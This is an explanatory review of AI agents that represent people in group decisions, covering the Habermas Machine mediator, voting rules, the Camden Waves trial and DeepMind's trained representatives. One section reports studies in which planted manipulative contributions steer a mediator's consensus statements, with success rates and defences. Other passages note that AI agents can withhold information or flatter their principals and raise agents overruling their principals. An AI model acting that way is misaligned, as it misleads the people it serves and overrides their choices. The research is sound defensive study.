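# AI representatives in collective decisions: whether they make group choices more accurate or more fragile

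## What an AI representative is, and when a group decision is accurate or fragile

An AI representative is a software agent that takes part in a group decision in place of a person. It learns the person's views, usually from an interview or a survey, and then argues, bargains, ranks options or votes on their behalf. Most current ones run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The person it represents is called its principal, a term from law and economics. A principal can also be a group, such as a company or a residents' association.

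Scholars proposed agents of this kind long before anyone could build a useful one. The best-known proposal is augmented democracy, which César Hidalgo put forward in 2018. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes it as a system between representative and direct democracy, in which software agents would let citizens take part more often, and on more specific questions, than elections allow.

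Supporters expect AI representatives to make group decisions more accurate because they would include people who don't currently take part. Critics worry that thousands of agents running on one model can make the same mistake with nobody checking. Both could be true of the same system, but seeing how requires defining "accurate" and "fragile" carefully.

### Mediators, simulations and representatives

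AI systems already do several easily confused jobs in group decisions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a report on a public platform where agents deliberate for their users, sorts these jobs by whether the people concerned are present and whether they can correct the AI.

A mediator helps people who are themselves taking part. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which each member of a group writes an opinion, the system drafts a statement of what the group has in common, the members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Anyone the draft misrepresents can object. But everyone must still read, write and come back for the next round, so human attention limits how many can join.

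A simulation replaces people with artificial citizens, which researchers use to test a hypothesis or rehearse a policy. The real citizens behind the data usually have no say over how the model portrays them. Many simulations use digital twins, which are models given data about one person to predict what that person would say or choose. Predicting the spread of opinion is hard, and a simulated debate should also reproduce how participants respond to one another. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared agents built from real respondents' records with a real poll. The agents failed to match the poll's first wave and gave too little weight to peers' arguments. Even an accurate simulation would raise a problem of consent. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that nobody should simulate a population without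 its participation or without accountability, partly because an accurate model of how people behave is also useful to those who want to manipulate them.

Like a simulation, an AI representative acts for someone who is absent, but its output counts in a real decision. Low and colleagues add the condition that the principal, the person being represented, supplies the views and can later inspect and change what the agent said. That condition matters more than the technology, since the same digital twin could be used in a simulation and then to cast a vote. Some systems that researchers call representatives give the principal no way to correct the agent, and in that respect they are closer to simulations.

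### The human participation they would replace

A fair comparison is between AI representatives and real assemblies, in which people are never all present, informed and equally heard. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lists low participation in voting and deliberation among democracy's longstanding problems. Those who take part have little time to study the issues, many of which are technical.

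Elections offer voters coarse choices. A vote for a party is a vote for its whole programme, including the parts the voter dislikes, and a ballot measure usually offers yes or no on a date the voter did not choose. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, which argues for proxies, emphasises that an agent could answer a long list of questions at any time of year, while the person it represents could manage only a handful every few years.

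Deliberation gives people a more detailed say, but only a few can take part. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a citizens' assembly, in which a sample of the public works through a contentious question together, takes several weekends and seats a few dozen people. Open consultations can take far longer. Tessler and colleagues cite the American effort to rewrite the rules for allocating donor kidneys, which took 20 years. It involved patients, doctors and advocates, and produced a formula that both medical practitioners and patient groups praised. Tessler and colleagues also point out that well-resourced groups, with more time and a better grasp of the procedure, tend to dominate consultations.

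Even among people who take part in a discussion, status and gender strongly affect who talks, according to research that Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) draw on in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They use it to design a discussion in which every agent sends one message per round. The political scientist James Fishkin calls the general difficulty a trilemma, because a process can combine any two of mass participation, equality and careful deliberation but struggles to deliver all three. AI representatives are an attempt to escape this trilemma by having an AI take part in each person's place.

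### The principal-agent problem

Sending a representative can create what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the agent's actions "may not always reflect the principal's best interests" (LaCroix 2026, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*). Employers have this problem with employees, shareholders with managers, and citizens with the politicians they elect.

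One problem is that the agent knows things the principal does not. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of a job candidate who knows far more about their own failings than the employer does. After hiring them, the employer may still not be able to tell whether they did the work well. Closer monitoring helps, but it takes time, and people often hire an agent because they lack the skill to judge the work.

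Instructions also cause problems, because nobody can write down everything they want. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly", which may close customers' complaints without resolving them. The problem is worse for a political representative. Someone who tells an agent to keep their taxes down, for example, has probably not thought to add an exception for when lower taxes would close the clinic. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on the public governance of AI, compares buying an electric car, where price and battery range may decide the matter, with taking a position on the climate law that subsidises the car. Judging the law means weighing costs against environmental benefits and fairness, and a small misreading of the principal's priorities can put the agent on the wrong side.

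The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described these problems as agency costs in 1976. The principal pays for monitoring, and the agent pays for bonding, which is whatever it does to commit itself to good conduct. The residual loss is the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those the principal would have made. Reducing one of these costs can increase another. For example, a principal who lets an agent join debates on its own saves hours of review, but more decisions can go wrong without the principal noticing.

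The old remedies for unfaithful representatives work poorly when the agent is an AI model. A politician who ignores the voters may lose the next election, and a manager who neglects the shareholders may lose a bonus. Kolt observes that pay and penalties work on self-interest, which AI systems arguably lack. This lack also seems to be an advantage, since an agent with no career to advance has one less reason to betray its principal. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, are otherwise wary of AI representatives, but they grant that politicians often represent their voters poorly and that an AI agent could in principle track its principal's preferences more faithfully.

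But LaCroix's account shows that even an agent whose incentives exactly match its principal's can act against her wishes if the two have different information. Kolt adds that where human agents fail through disloyalty, AI agents often fail through incompetence, especially in situations unlike those in their training. Having no career to protect doesn't guarantee that an AI agent will be honest either. Kolt notes that AI agents can already withhold information strategically and flatter the people they serve.

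Monitoring also gets harder. A principal who must check every message gains little from delegating. Better tools for inspecting models may not make an agent's information fully visible. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that a model may hold relevant information in internal states that people cannot interpret, and that seeing those states would not reliably reveal what the agent will do.

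The change that matters most for group decisions is how easily AI representatives can be copied. A town's 500 human representatives have different upbringings, prejudices and blind spots, whereas 500 AI representatives may be copies of one model, each with a different interview in its memory. If so, the training choices of the company that supplies the model affect every representative, and the company's interests need not match those of any principal.

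### Four things "accurate" can mean

Suppose a town is voting on a flood wall. One resident opposes it because she mistakenly believes her street lies above the flood line. A serious flood would destroy her house. What should an accurate representative do?

Fidelity is how closely an AI representative's words and choices match those of the person it represents. If accuracy means fidelity, the representative should vote no when that person would vote no. Researchers can measure fidelity by hiding some of the person's real answers and checking whether the representative predicts them.

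A town council might care less about how closely each agent matches its resident than about whether the vote on the wall comes out as it would have if all the residents had voted themselves. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define representation in this way in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They argue that requiring an agent to copy a person is too strict a test, because much of what a person says, such as the exact phrasing, doesn't affect the outcome. It is also too lenient, because small departures from the person's behaviour can compound as the discussion goes on. They instead judge an agent by whether putting it through the same decision procedure in the person's place leads to an outcome worth the same to the participants. A modelling study covered in the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that,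 under a range of assumptions, artificial delegates for absent people gave results in line with full turnout, though this may not hold for real electorates.

Accuracy can also mean being right about the facts, such as whether the river will flood. If most residents share the woman's mistake, perfectly faithful agents will reproduce it, and the town will make the decision its people wanted, based on a false belief. Lazar and Manuali write that one of the main arguments for democracy is that collective intelligence produces better decisions, but they doubt that this benefit survives delegation. Citizens bring different pieces of knowledge and correct one another. Agents may think more alike, which would also make it harder to apply the jury theorem, the classic result that a majority of many independent judges is reliable if each is right more often than wrong.

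Finally, an accurate decision might be one that serves people's interests, in which case the agent should vote for the wall. This raises the old question of whether a representative should be a delegate or a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes a delegate as a mouthpiece who tries to act as the constituents would, and a trustee as someone who uses their own judgement of what is good for the constituents. An agent that overrules its principal for her own good could be accurate in this sense but score badly on fidelity. A claim that AI representatives are "90% accurate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of accuracy the researchers measured.

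People want more from a collective decision than accuracy. Lazar and Manuali object that citizens cannot develop civic virtue by handing politics to a machine, and that those on the losing side need a transparent procedure to accept defeat. Both objections could still apply to a system that was accurate in all four senses.

### Fragility, and a vote of 52 to 48

A group decision is fragile when an attack, a missing correction, or a small fault shared by many of its parts can cause a large or unnoticed failure. Simple arithmetic shows that a decision can be fragile even when each AI representative is faithful to the person it represents.

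Suppose 52,000 of 100,000 voters favour a proposal and 48,000 oppose it, and each has an AI proxy that votes correctly 90% of the time. If the roughly 10,000 errors fall at random, about 5,200 supporters' proxies vote no and about 4,800 opponents' proxies vote yes. The expected count in favour is 52,000 − 5,200 + 4,800 = 51,600, so the majority shrinks slightly but the proposal still passes. Chance would almost never reverse that result, because with independent errors the count typically strays from 51,600 by only about 95 votes.

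If the proxies instead share a fault that turns support into opposition, perhaps because the model misreads one phrase in the proposal, all 10,000 errors change a yes to a no. The yes count falls to 42,000 and the proposal fails by a wide margin, although the proxies are right as often as before.

| How the 10,000 errors fall | Yes turned to no | No turned to yes | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
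| At random | 5,200 | 4,800 | 51,600 | Passes |
| Leaning 60 to 40 against | 6,000 | 4,000 | 50,000 | Tie |
| All against | 10,000 | 0 | 42,000 | Fails |

The middle row is worrying because the fault can defeat the proposal without being close to total. The proposal loses once more than 6,000 of the 10,000 errors run against it. In a closer contest, a smaller imbalance in the errors would be enough.

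Human elections have a similar weakness, because the people who abstain are not a random sample of citizens either. If there are no proxies, and 40% of supporters and 45% of opponents turn out, the proposal loses by 20,800 votes to 21,600, even though most citizens favour it. Proxies would remove this error but introduce their own. Whether that is an improvement depends on the size and direction of the errors in each case, which an average fidelity score does not measure.

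There is reason to expect AI systems to err in the same direction. Lazar and Manuali argue that when people summarise public consultations, the biases of many readers tend to cancel out, whereas one model handles vastly more cases and applies its bias to all of them. Letting agents discuss the matter first may not help. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) reports that slight changes to the prompt altered discussions within committees of AI models and often reversed their recommendations, even in a setup where exact reruns gave identical discussions.

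Attackers can exploit this sensitivity by planting text that steers the model, and they have more reason to do so when the stakes are higher. The Cooperative AI Foundation also describes a cruder method, in which a participant on a platform like Habermolt could send in several agents or tell one to take a more extreme position than their own.

Principals can remedy much of this through revision, which means checking what their agents did and correcting it. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that if they never do, the agent ends up reflecting the firm that built its model instead of the person. Low and colleagues add that the damage "may be invisible to the people it affects". This could happen in the vote above. The 10,000 voters whose votes changed are best placed to expose the fault, but each would find only one wrong vote, no more than they would expect from a proxy with 90% fidelity.

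## An AI mediator that drafts a group's shared statement

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, lets people object to a misrepresentation while the discussion is still going on, when objecting is easiest. Participants write, vote and criticise for themselves, and AI only drafts text for them to approve. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

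The Habermas Machine copies a technique of human mediators called the caucus, in which the mediator meets each party privately before proposing something they might all accept. Participants never talk to one another and see only the statements the system drafts from everyone's contributions.

### From opinions to a revised statement

In a typical session, about five people spent an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, they had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The opinions averaged 65 words and usually gave a reason as well as a position.

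A language model then read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements for the group. The researchers had trained it further on statements that earlier participants rated highly. A second, much smaller model predicted how each participant would rank the 16 candidates. It had learned from earlier participants' rankings, broken down into pairs in which a person preferred one statement to another. For each person, the model gives every statement a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the observed choices under the Bradley-Terry formula:

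P(person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of preferring either statement, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

An aggregation rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The system repeated this several times, and participants ranked the winning drafts themselves. The same rule then combined their rankings to choose the group's initial statement. Everyone privately wrote a critique of it, the system drafted revised statements in response, and the group ranked those too. Finally, each person chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

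The second model is a small-scale AI representative, because it votes on each person's behalf in a simulated election. It would be a full representative if it were also trained to write the person's opinions and critiques. Its mistakes matter less than a proxy's would, because the real people vote afterwards, but those people can't rescue a good draft that the predicted votes have eliminated. According to a 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to participants' approval of the statements.

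### A winner when majorities run in a circle

The aggregation rule is the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. It can find a winner even when the group's preferences are circular. Suppose nine people rank three drafts:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Draft A beats draft B by six votes to three, and B beats C by seven to two. But C beats A by five to four, so every draft loses to one of the others.

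The Schulze method also counts indirect wins. A path from one draft to another is a chain of majority wins, and it is only as strong as the smallest majority in the chain. For each pair of drafts, the method compares the strongest path in each direction.

- **A against B:** A beats B directly with six votes. B reaches A only through C, with majorities of seven and five, so that path has a strength of five. A is ahead, six to five.
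- **A against C:** A reaches C through B, with majorities of six and seven, so that path has a strength of six. C beats A directly with five votes. A is ahead again, six to five.

A therefore wins. In effect, the method has overridden the narrowest majority in the circle, C's five to four over A.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which very similar statements don't split the vote, because a language model can easily write the same thing twice in slightly different words. If only first choices counted, A would win the example with four votes. But if the model had written two versions of A, A's supporters might split two and two, and B would win with three. Under the Schulze method, both versions would still beat B six to three, and one of them would win.

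Rankings also make exaggeration less useful. An earlier version of the system added up scores for how much each person liked a statement, which could reward people for overstating their feelings. In a ranking, a person can put a draft last, but that last place counts no more than anyone else's.

### What the experiments found

The experiments took place in 2023 and used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the results are dated. Even then, a newer model was not automatically a better mediator. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their specially trained system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they had only given instructions.

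To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for writing the statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead, and the study included no professional mediators. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

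That comparison left out the critique stage. In three further cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked a text more after working on it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system produced some of the new statements without using them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that drew on their critiques.

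Groups also ended up less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. The gap widened by about eight points on average. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their groups did not converge.

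It is less clear that AI caused the convergence. An exploratory analysis found a similar effect in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be mediation itself. Convergence also doesn't make a group right about the facts. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so in the town voting on a flood wall, it could draft a popular statement that repeats a mistake the residents share.

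To study minority views, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. The initial statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, exactly in proportion, and the revised statements gave them 0.36, apparently because the minority's critiques pulled the text towards their views. People's own views more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The measure is crude, because an opinion's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly its author agreed or disagreed, and a statement can be at the right point without mentioning the minority's reasons.

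The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises recruitment for such assemblies, recruited 200 people who together matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. There was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups on five of the questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

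When separate groups move the same way after using the same model, the model's bias is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers checked whether groups moved towards whichever side the drafts favoured and found no significant link, but with only nine questions, the test could have missed a moderate bias.

### Participation, equality and quality

The experiments tested the system with groups of five people. Tessler and colleagues (2026) ask whether it could ease Fishkin's trilemma, the difficulty of achieving mass participation, equality and deliberation together. Elections achieve mass participation and equality, since everyone may vote and every vote counts the same, but they don't require discussion. Online forums allow huge numbers of people to discuss an issue, but organised interests can dominate them. In deliberative polls, a representative sample studies and discusses an issue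 before answering questions about it. These polls provide equality and deliberation, but most budgets that organisers can afford cover only a few hundred people.

The paper examines equality at each stage of the simulated election. The drafts should cover the range of opinion in the group, because a fair vote does little for someone who dislikes every draft. The 2024 system did nothing to ensure this beyond removing exact duplicates. The predicted rankings should be equally accurate for everyone, but language models may make worse predictions for people who write in non-standard English or another language. The paper compares this to giving some voters a confusing ballot. It suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking them questions when a prediction is uncertain. The aggregation rule is the easiest stage to inspect and adjust, for instance to give a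 minority more weight, though somebody would have to decide how much.

The number of opinions a model can read no longer limits participation much, because the amount of text that leading models could take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Checking the result is harder, since nobody can easily tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that the model invented. Tessler and colleagues propose working in groups of groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would draft a statement for each table. It would then look for common ground among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

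The proposal could shut out minority views. Suppose 30% of the residents hold a minority view, residents are assigned to tables at random, and each table reports only what most of its members think. The minority would be the majority at about five of the 100 tables, and its view would almost certainly disappear at the next level. The Habermas Machine blends opinions instead of just counting them, so the view might survive, but only if the statements at each level include the disagreement. The proposal still needs testing on real groups.

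The paper suggests improving deliberation by adding assistants that supply vetted information or help people put their views into words. These could narrow the gap between confident writers and everyone else. They would also let an AI system talk privately with each participant before the group stage, which the paper warns carries a risk of manipulation. Each addition also takes more of people's time. Limited human attention led Low and colleagues to agents that deliberate for their users.

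### Several statements instead of one

A group may have no common ground worth stating. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a short list, or slate, of statements that together represent the range of opinion. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, traditionally deals with a fixed set of options, but here a language model writes the options during the process.

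Suppose a slate of five statements must represent 100 people, with 20 people per statement. The process scores a statement by the lowest rating it would get from the 20 people who like it most, and looks for the statement with the highest score. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

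The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the process matches each statement to n/k people, rounded up or down. If a group of at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement at or above a certain level, the guarantee ensures that at least one of them is matched to a statement they rate at or above that level. In the example, 20 people who share a view can't all be matched to statements they like less than one they could have agreed on.

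The proof starts with any such group and the first round in which the process sets aside one of its members. The whole group was still available until then, so the process could have chosen the group's shared statement. The statement it did choose must therefore be one that all 20 people matched to it rate at or above that level. The group member set aside in that round is one of those 20, so the process has not ignored the whole group.

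This guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, but it holds only approximately in practice because it assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts people's ratings perfectly. In tests by Fish and colleagues, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings really differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time.

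The results were still encouraging. The researchers collected the views of 100 Americans on abortion policy, produced five statements, and matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of them. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the approach to sets of statements with a limited budget, such as a total length. A statement that uses more of the budget has to represent more people, though the method guarantees this only approximately.

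A slate of statements is better for showing where people stand, and a single statement is better when the group has to sign something. If a town splits 60 to 40, a slate of five could give three statements to the larger side and two to the smaller. The council would then know what both sides think but would still have to decide.

### Objections to the single statement

The Habermas Machine's training rewards statements that people endorse, and a statement can win endorsement by being too vague to reject. Tessler and colleagues concede that this could produce short, bland text in large groups. It did not seem to in groups of five, where the outside judges found the AI's statements more informative than the human mediators'. That result answers the concern for small groups, but it is little evidence about a group of 1,000, where finding something specific that everyone accepts is much harder.

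A deeper objection is that agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics who raise it. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, target and aggregation rule builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also argue that treating democracy as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

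The system's designers reply that common ground need not mean full agreement. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is partly persuasive, but the system selects the drafts it predicts people will rank highest, so it will reject an honest account of a disagreement if it predicts that people will prefer another draft.

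Summarising also loses information. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that every summary determines what an institution learns. She wants AI summaries of public input to be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, and let readers trace claims back to the evidence. She also wants the people represented to be able to contest the summary, and the summary to connect to a real decision. Participants in the Habermas Machine can contest its drafts at the critique stage. Tracing a claim is harder once a statement combines hundreds of opinions, although the tables and clusters described above would help.

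Another concern is that participants have no contact with each other. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) says the rounds of critique take people beyond their first opinions, but calls the process a very controlled form of deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet may not build the trust and empathy needed to carry out what they agreed. But they argue that privacy frees people from social pressure, and note that participants in the 2024 study almost never reported feeling pushed towards a view.

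None of the experiments included an ordinary conversation. People in the unmediated groups read and rated one another's opinions but could not answer them, so it remains unknown how the Habermas Machine compares with five people talking around a table.

### Camden's online conversation about social care

Waves, a €1 million digital democracy project led by the British think tank Demos, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It tested tools meant to do some of a mediator's work, though not the Habermas Machine. Its first trial, on adult social care in the London borough of Camden, ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and alternated between the wider public and a small panel.

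Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they needed care. 59% of them had never taken part in a council decision. A representative panel of 41 then heard from experts and proposed 71 actions. Over 550 residents commented on the panel's progress, and 30 panel members returned to write a set of expectations for the council, the government and others. The panel had defined consensus as 73% support, and its expectations received between 83% and 97%.

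These are good results, but AI contributed little to the consensus. The first tool, Remesh, predicts how residents would vote on ideas they haven't seen, to identify likely points of agreement. The council had unresolved technical questions about this feature and did not use its results. The second, PSi, runs audio discussions that were supposed to need fewer human facilitators. It still needed some, and staff had to check its AI analysis by hand. With 71 actions to get through, the discussions lasted only ten minutes each, and many participants may never have discussed some of the ideas. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), a companion report on what residents concluded, treats the resulting ranking as only an early step, and the panel did its final work on Zoom.

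In January 2026, Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* gave a mixed account of doing without facilitators. Groups sat in silence at first and quieter members barely spoke, though the discussions improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they had been able to share their views, but several would have preferred to see one another. The trial supports both the idea that online tools can bring in many new people and the critics' view that the conversation still depends on human contact.

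### When participants' text distorts the result

An AI mediator bases the group's statement on what participants write, so a participant can try to distort it, most simply by lying about their views. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine depends on participants being sincere, and that people who use it repeatedly may learn how to influence the outcome.

Text can also manipulate the language model directly. Jairo Gudiño-Rosero studied this risk in the third chapter of his thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. He had seven fairly small language models write consensus statements from opinions in the Habermas Machine experiments, and measured how often one manipulative contribution changed a statement's position.

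The risk was greatest where opinion was evenly balanced. In tests that pushed towards agreement with a proposal, 79% of statements that originally took no clear side changed to support it, compared with 58% of those that originally opposed it. Every model was more vulnerable in the balanced cases. Nearly all of them also moved more readily towards positions in the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties than towards those of left-wing pro-independence parties. This weakness could therefore change the outcome of close decisions, many of them in the same direction.

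The thesis tested three layers of defence on one of the models. Without any of them, manipulation changed 57.9% of the statements. A detector that removed suspicious contributions reduced this to 47.7%. Converting each remaining contribution into a stated position and a list of reasons reduced it to 41.6%. Training the model to count the positions and work out the majority before writing produced the largest drop, to 20.2%.

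The defences have drawbacks. They changed the position of about 15% of the statements even when nobody was attempting manipulation. Reducing opinions to lists can lose nuance, and tying the statement to the majority view could undo the extra weight that the Habermas Machine's revisions gave to minorities. Attackers can also study any published detector and learn to avoid it.

These tests covered only the drafting stage. In the full Habermas Machine, a distorted draft would still have to win a vote among the people it misrepresents, and they could then criticise it. Nobody has measured how much these steps protect against distortion, but any protection depends on the participants being there to read the draft.

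## Training a model to speak for an absent participant

Someone may write an opinion for the Habermas Machine but have to leave before the draft statement appears. Jarrett and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included several of the system's designers, trained language models to write that person's critique of the draft. They presented the work in 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and posted it online in February 2025. The models are now very old, but the team's definition of a good representative, based on the group's result instead of the representative's wording, is still useful.

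### Copying a person or matching the result

The definition treats a group decision as a procedure that moves from one situation to the next until it reaches an outcome. The table lists its parts, with the Habermas Machine as the example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| N | The participants | Three to five people |
| θ_i | The preferences of participant i | Which statements she would like, and how much |
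| π_i | Her behaviour, meaning how likely she is to make each possible contribution in each situation | The opinions and critiques she might write |
| τ | The mechanism, which turns a situation and everyone's contributions into the next situation | The AI mediator |
| ω | The outcome, which is the final situation | The revised statement |
| g_i(ω, θ_i) | Her payoff, meaning what the outcome is worth to her | How far she agrees with the revised statement |

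Jarrett and colleagues write π* for the whole group's real behaviour and π̃ for its behaviour when models replace some or all of the members. They ask when the two are equivalent.

The obvious test is copying. In every situation x, the models must be exactly as likely as the people to make each contribution u:

π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x)

A model that made all of a participant's points but none of her spelling mistakes would fail the test, so the test is too strict if the mediator ignores spelling. It is also too weak, because no real model copies perfectly, and checking each situation separately misses how an error in one affects the next. A slightly wrong opinion can produce a different draft, which then prompts critiques the real group would never have written.

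A single-step test takes the mechanism into account. It uses a function that scores situations and contributions, and compares the models' expected score one step later with the real group's. The models pass if the two match from every starting point, for every mechanism and scoring function under consideration. This is still too strict, because one of the functions might score style. In the proof, a representative always conveys the right content in one fixed style. A function that scores style would distinguish it from the person at the next step, even if style never affects anyone's payoff. If the test covers every conceivable mechanism and scoring function, only an exact copy passes.

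Jarrett and colleagues prefer to run the whole procedure and compare the expected payoffs at the end. The fixed-style representative passes this test. So does any exact copy, along with many representatives that say something different on the way to an equally good result. Their measure of how far a representative falls short is:

Representativity(π*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ )

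Here Q is one of the payoff functions under consideration, E[Q(ω)] is the expected payoff from the outcome, and L measures the gap between the two expectations. The maximum is the worst gap under any mechanism in a chosen set. Despite the name, a lower score is better and zero is perfect.

The choice of mechanism matters a great deal. Suppose five neighbours are deciding whether to close their street to cars at weekends. Four are in favour and Amina is against. Keeping it open is worth 10 points to her and closing it is worth nothing. Her AI representative misunderstands her and votes to close it.

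| Mechanism | Amina's expected payoff if she votes | If her representative votes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One ballot, drawn at random, decides | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Closure needs a unanimous vote | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A representativity score means little without a list of the procedures it covers. A representative that got her view backwards receives a perfect score if the set contains only majority voting, but the worst possible score if it also contains the unanimity rule. Including every conceivable procedure would not solve this, since some would react to spelling and so would again require a near-exact copy.

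### The experiment with missing critiques

The data came from 1,662 rounds of the Habermas Machine, in which 2,290 people in the UK wrote opinions and critiques in groups of three to five. The researchers wrote 175 questions by hand, used a language model to generate 10,000 similar ones, and removed those that were offensive, nonsensical or uncontroversial, which left 5,645.

The researchers trained the representatives on 1,332 rounds with 1,828 people and kept 330 rounds with 462 people for validation. No person or question appeared in both sets, so validation tested the models on new people and new questions. But the researchers also used the validation set to decide when to stop training and which personal information to include, so it was not a fully independent test.

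The representatives were two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each received the question, the person's opinion on it and the draft statement. It also received the person's opinions and critiques on other questions from the same session, which were the most useful extra information. Adding demographic details such as age, income and voting history made almost no further difference. Models that received demographic details instead of the person's past writing did much worse.

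One participant accepted a tax on large fortunes but warned that too severe a tax would drive wealthy people out of the country. After training, the larger model agreed with the draft and repeated the warning. The smaller one left out the warning and wrote that the draft captured the nuances well. Before training, the smaller model had opposed the tax and cited a revenue figure of £45 billion.

To test how the representatives affected the group's result, the researchers substituted their critiques for one person's or everyone's, and the mediator wrote a new revised statement. A separate model then estimated how strongly the replaced participants would agree with it. Representatives without the special training lowered these estimates significantly, while the trained ones lowered them little or not at all.

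Jarrett and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, to compare the new statements with the ones that the real critiques had produced. When only one person was missing, all the representatives did about equally well, and even the weakest came within 13% of the best achievable score. The researchers suspect that this has more to do with the mediator than with the representatives, because they had noticed that the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. When models replaced the whole group, the weakest representative fell 30% short of the best achievable score, and the larger trained model was clearly ahead.

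The mediator's habit makes replacing one person with a representative a weak test of that representative, especially when the person has an unusual concern. If the mediator would have ignored her critique anyway, leaving it out does no measurable harm.

Language models made all of these judgements about the final statements. The participants never saw what their representatives had helped to write, so nobody knows whether they would have endorsed it. The model that estimated their agreement came from the same research programme as the mediator, and the two may have shared blind spots. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative, and say they built theirs for simulations that test decision procedures before people use them.

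The experiment also tested less than the definition requires. The definition concerns the worst case over a set of mechanisms, but the experiment used a single mediator and reported averages. Training rewarded the model for copying the real critiques, but not for reaching an equivalent result. The participants were only partly absent, because each had already written an opinion on the question.

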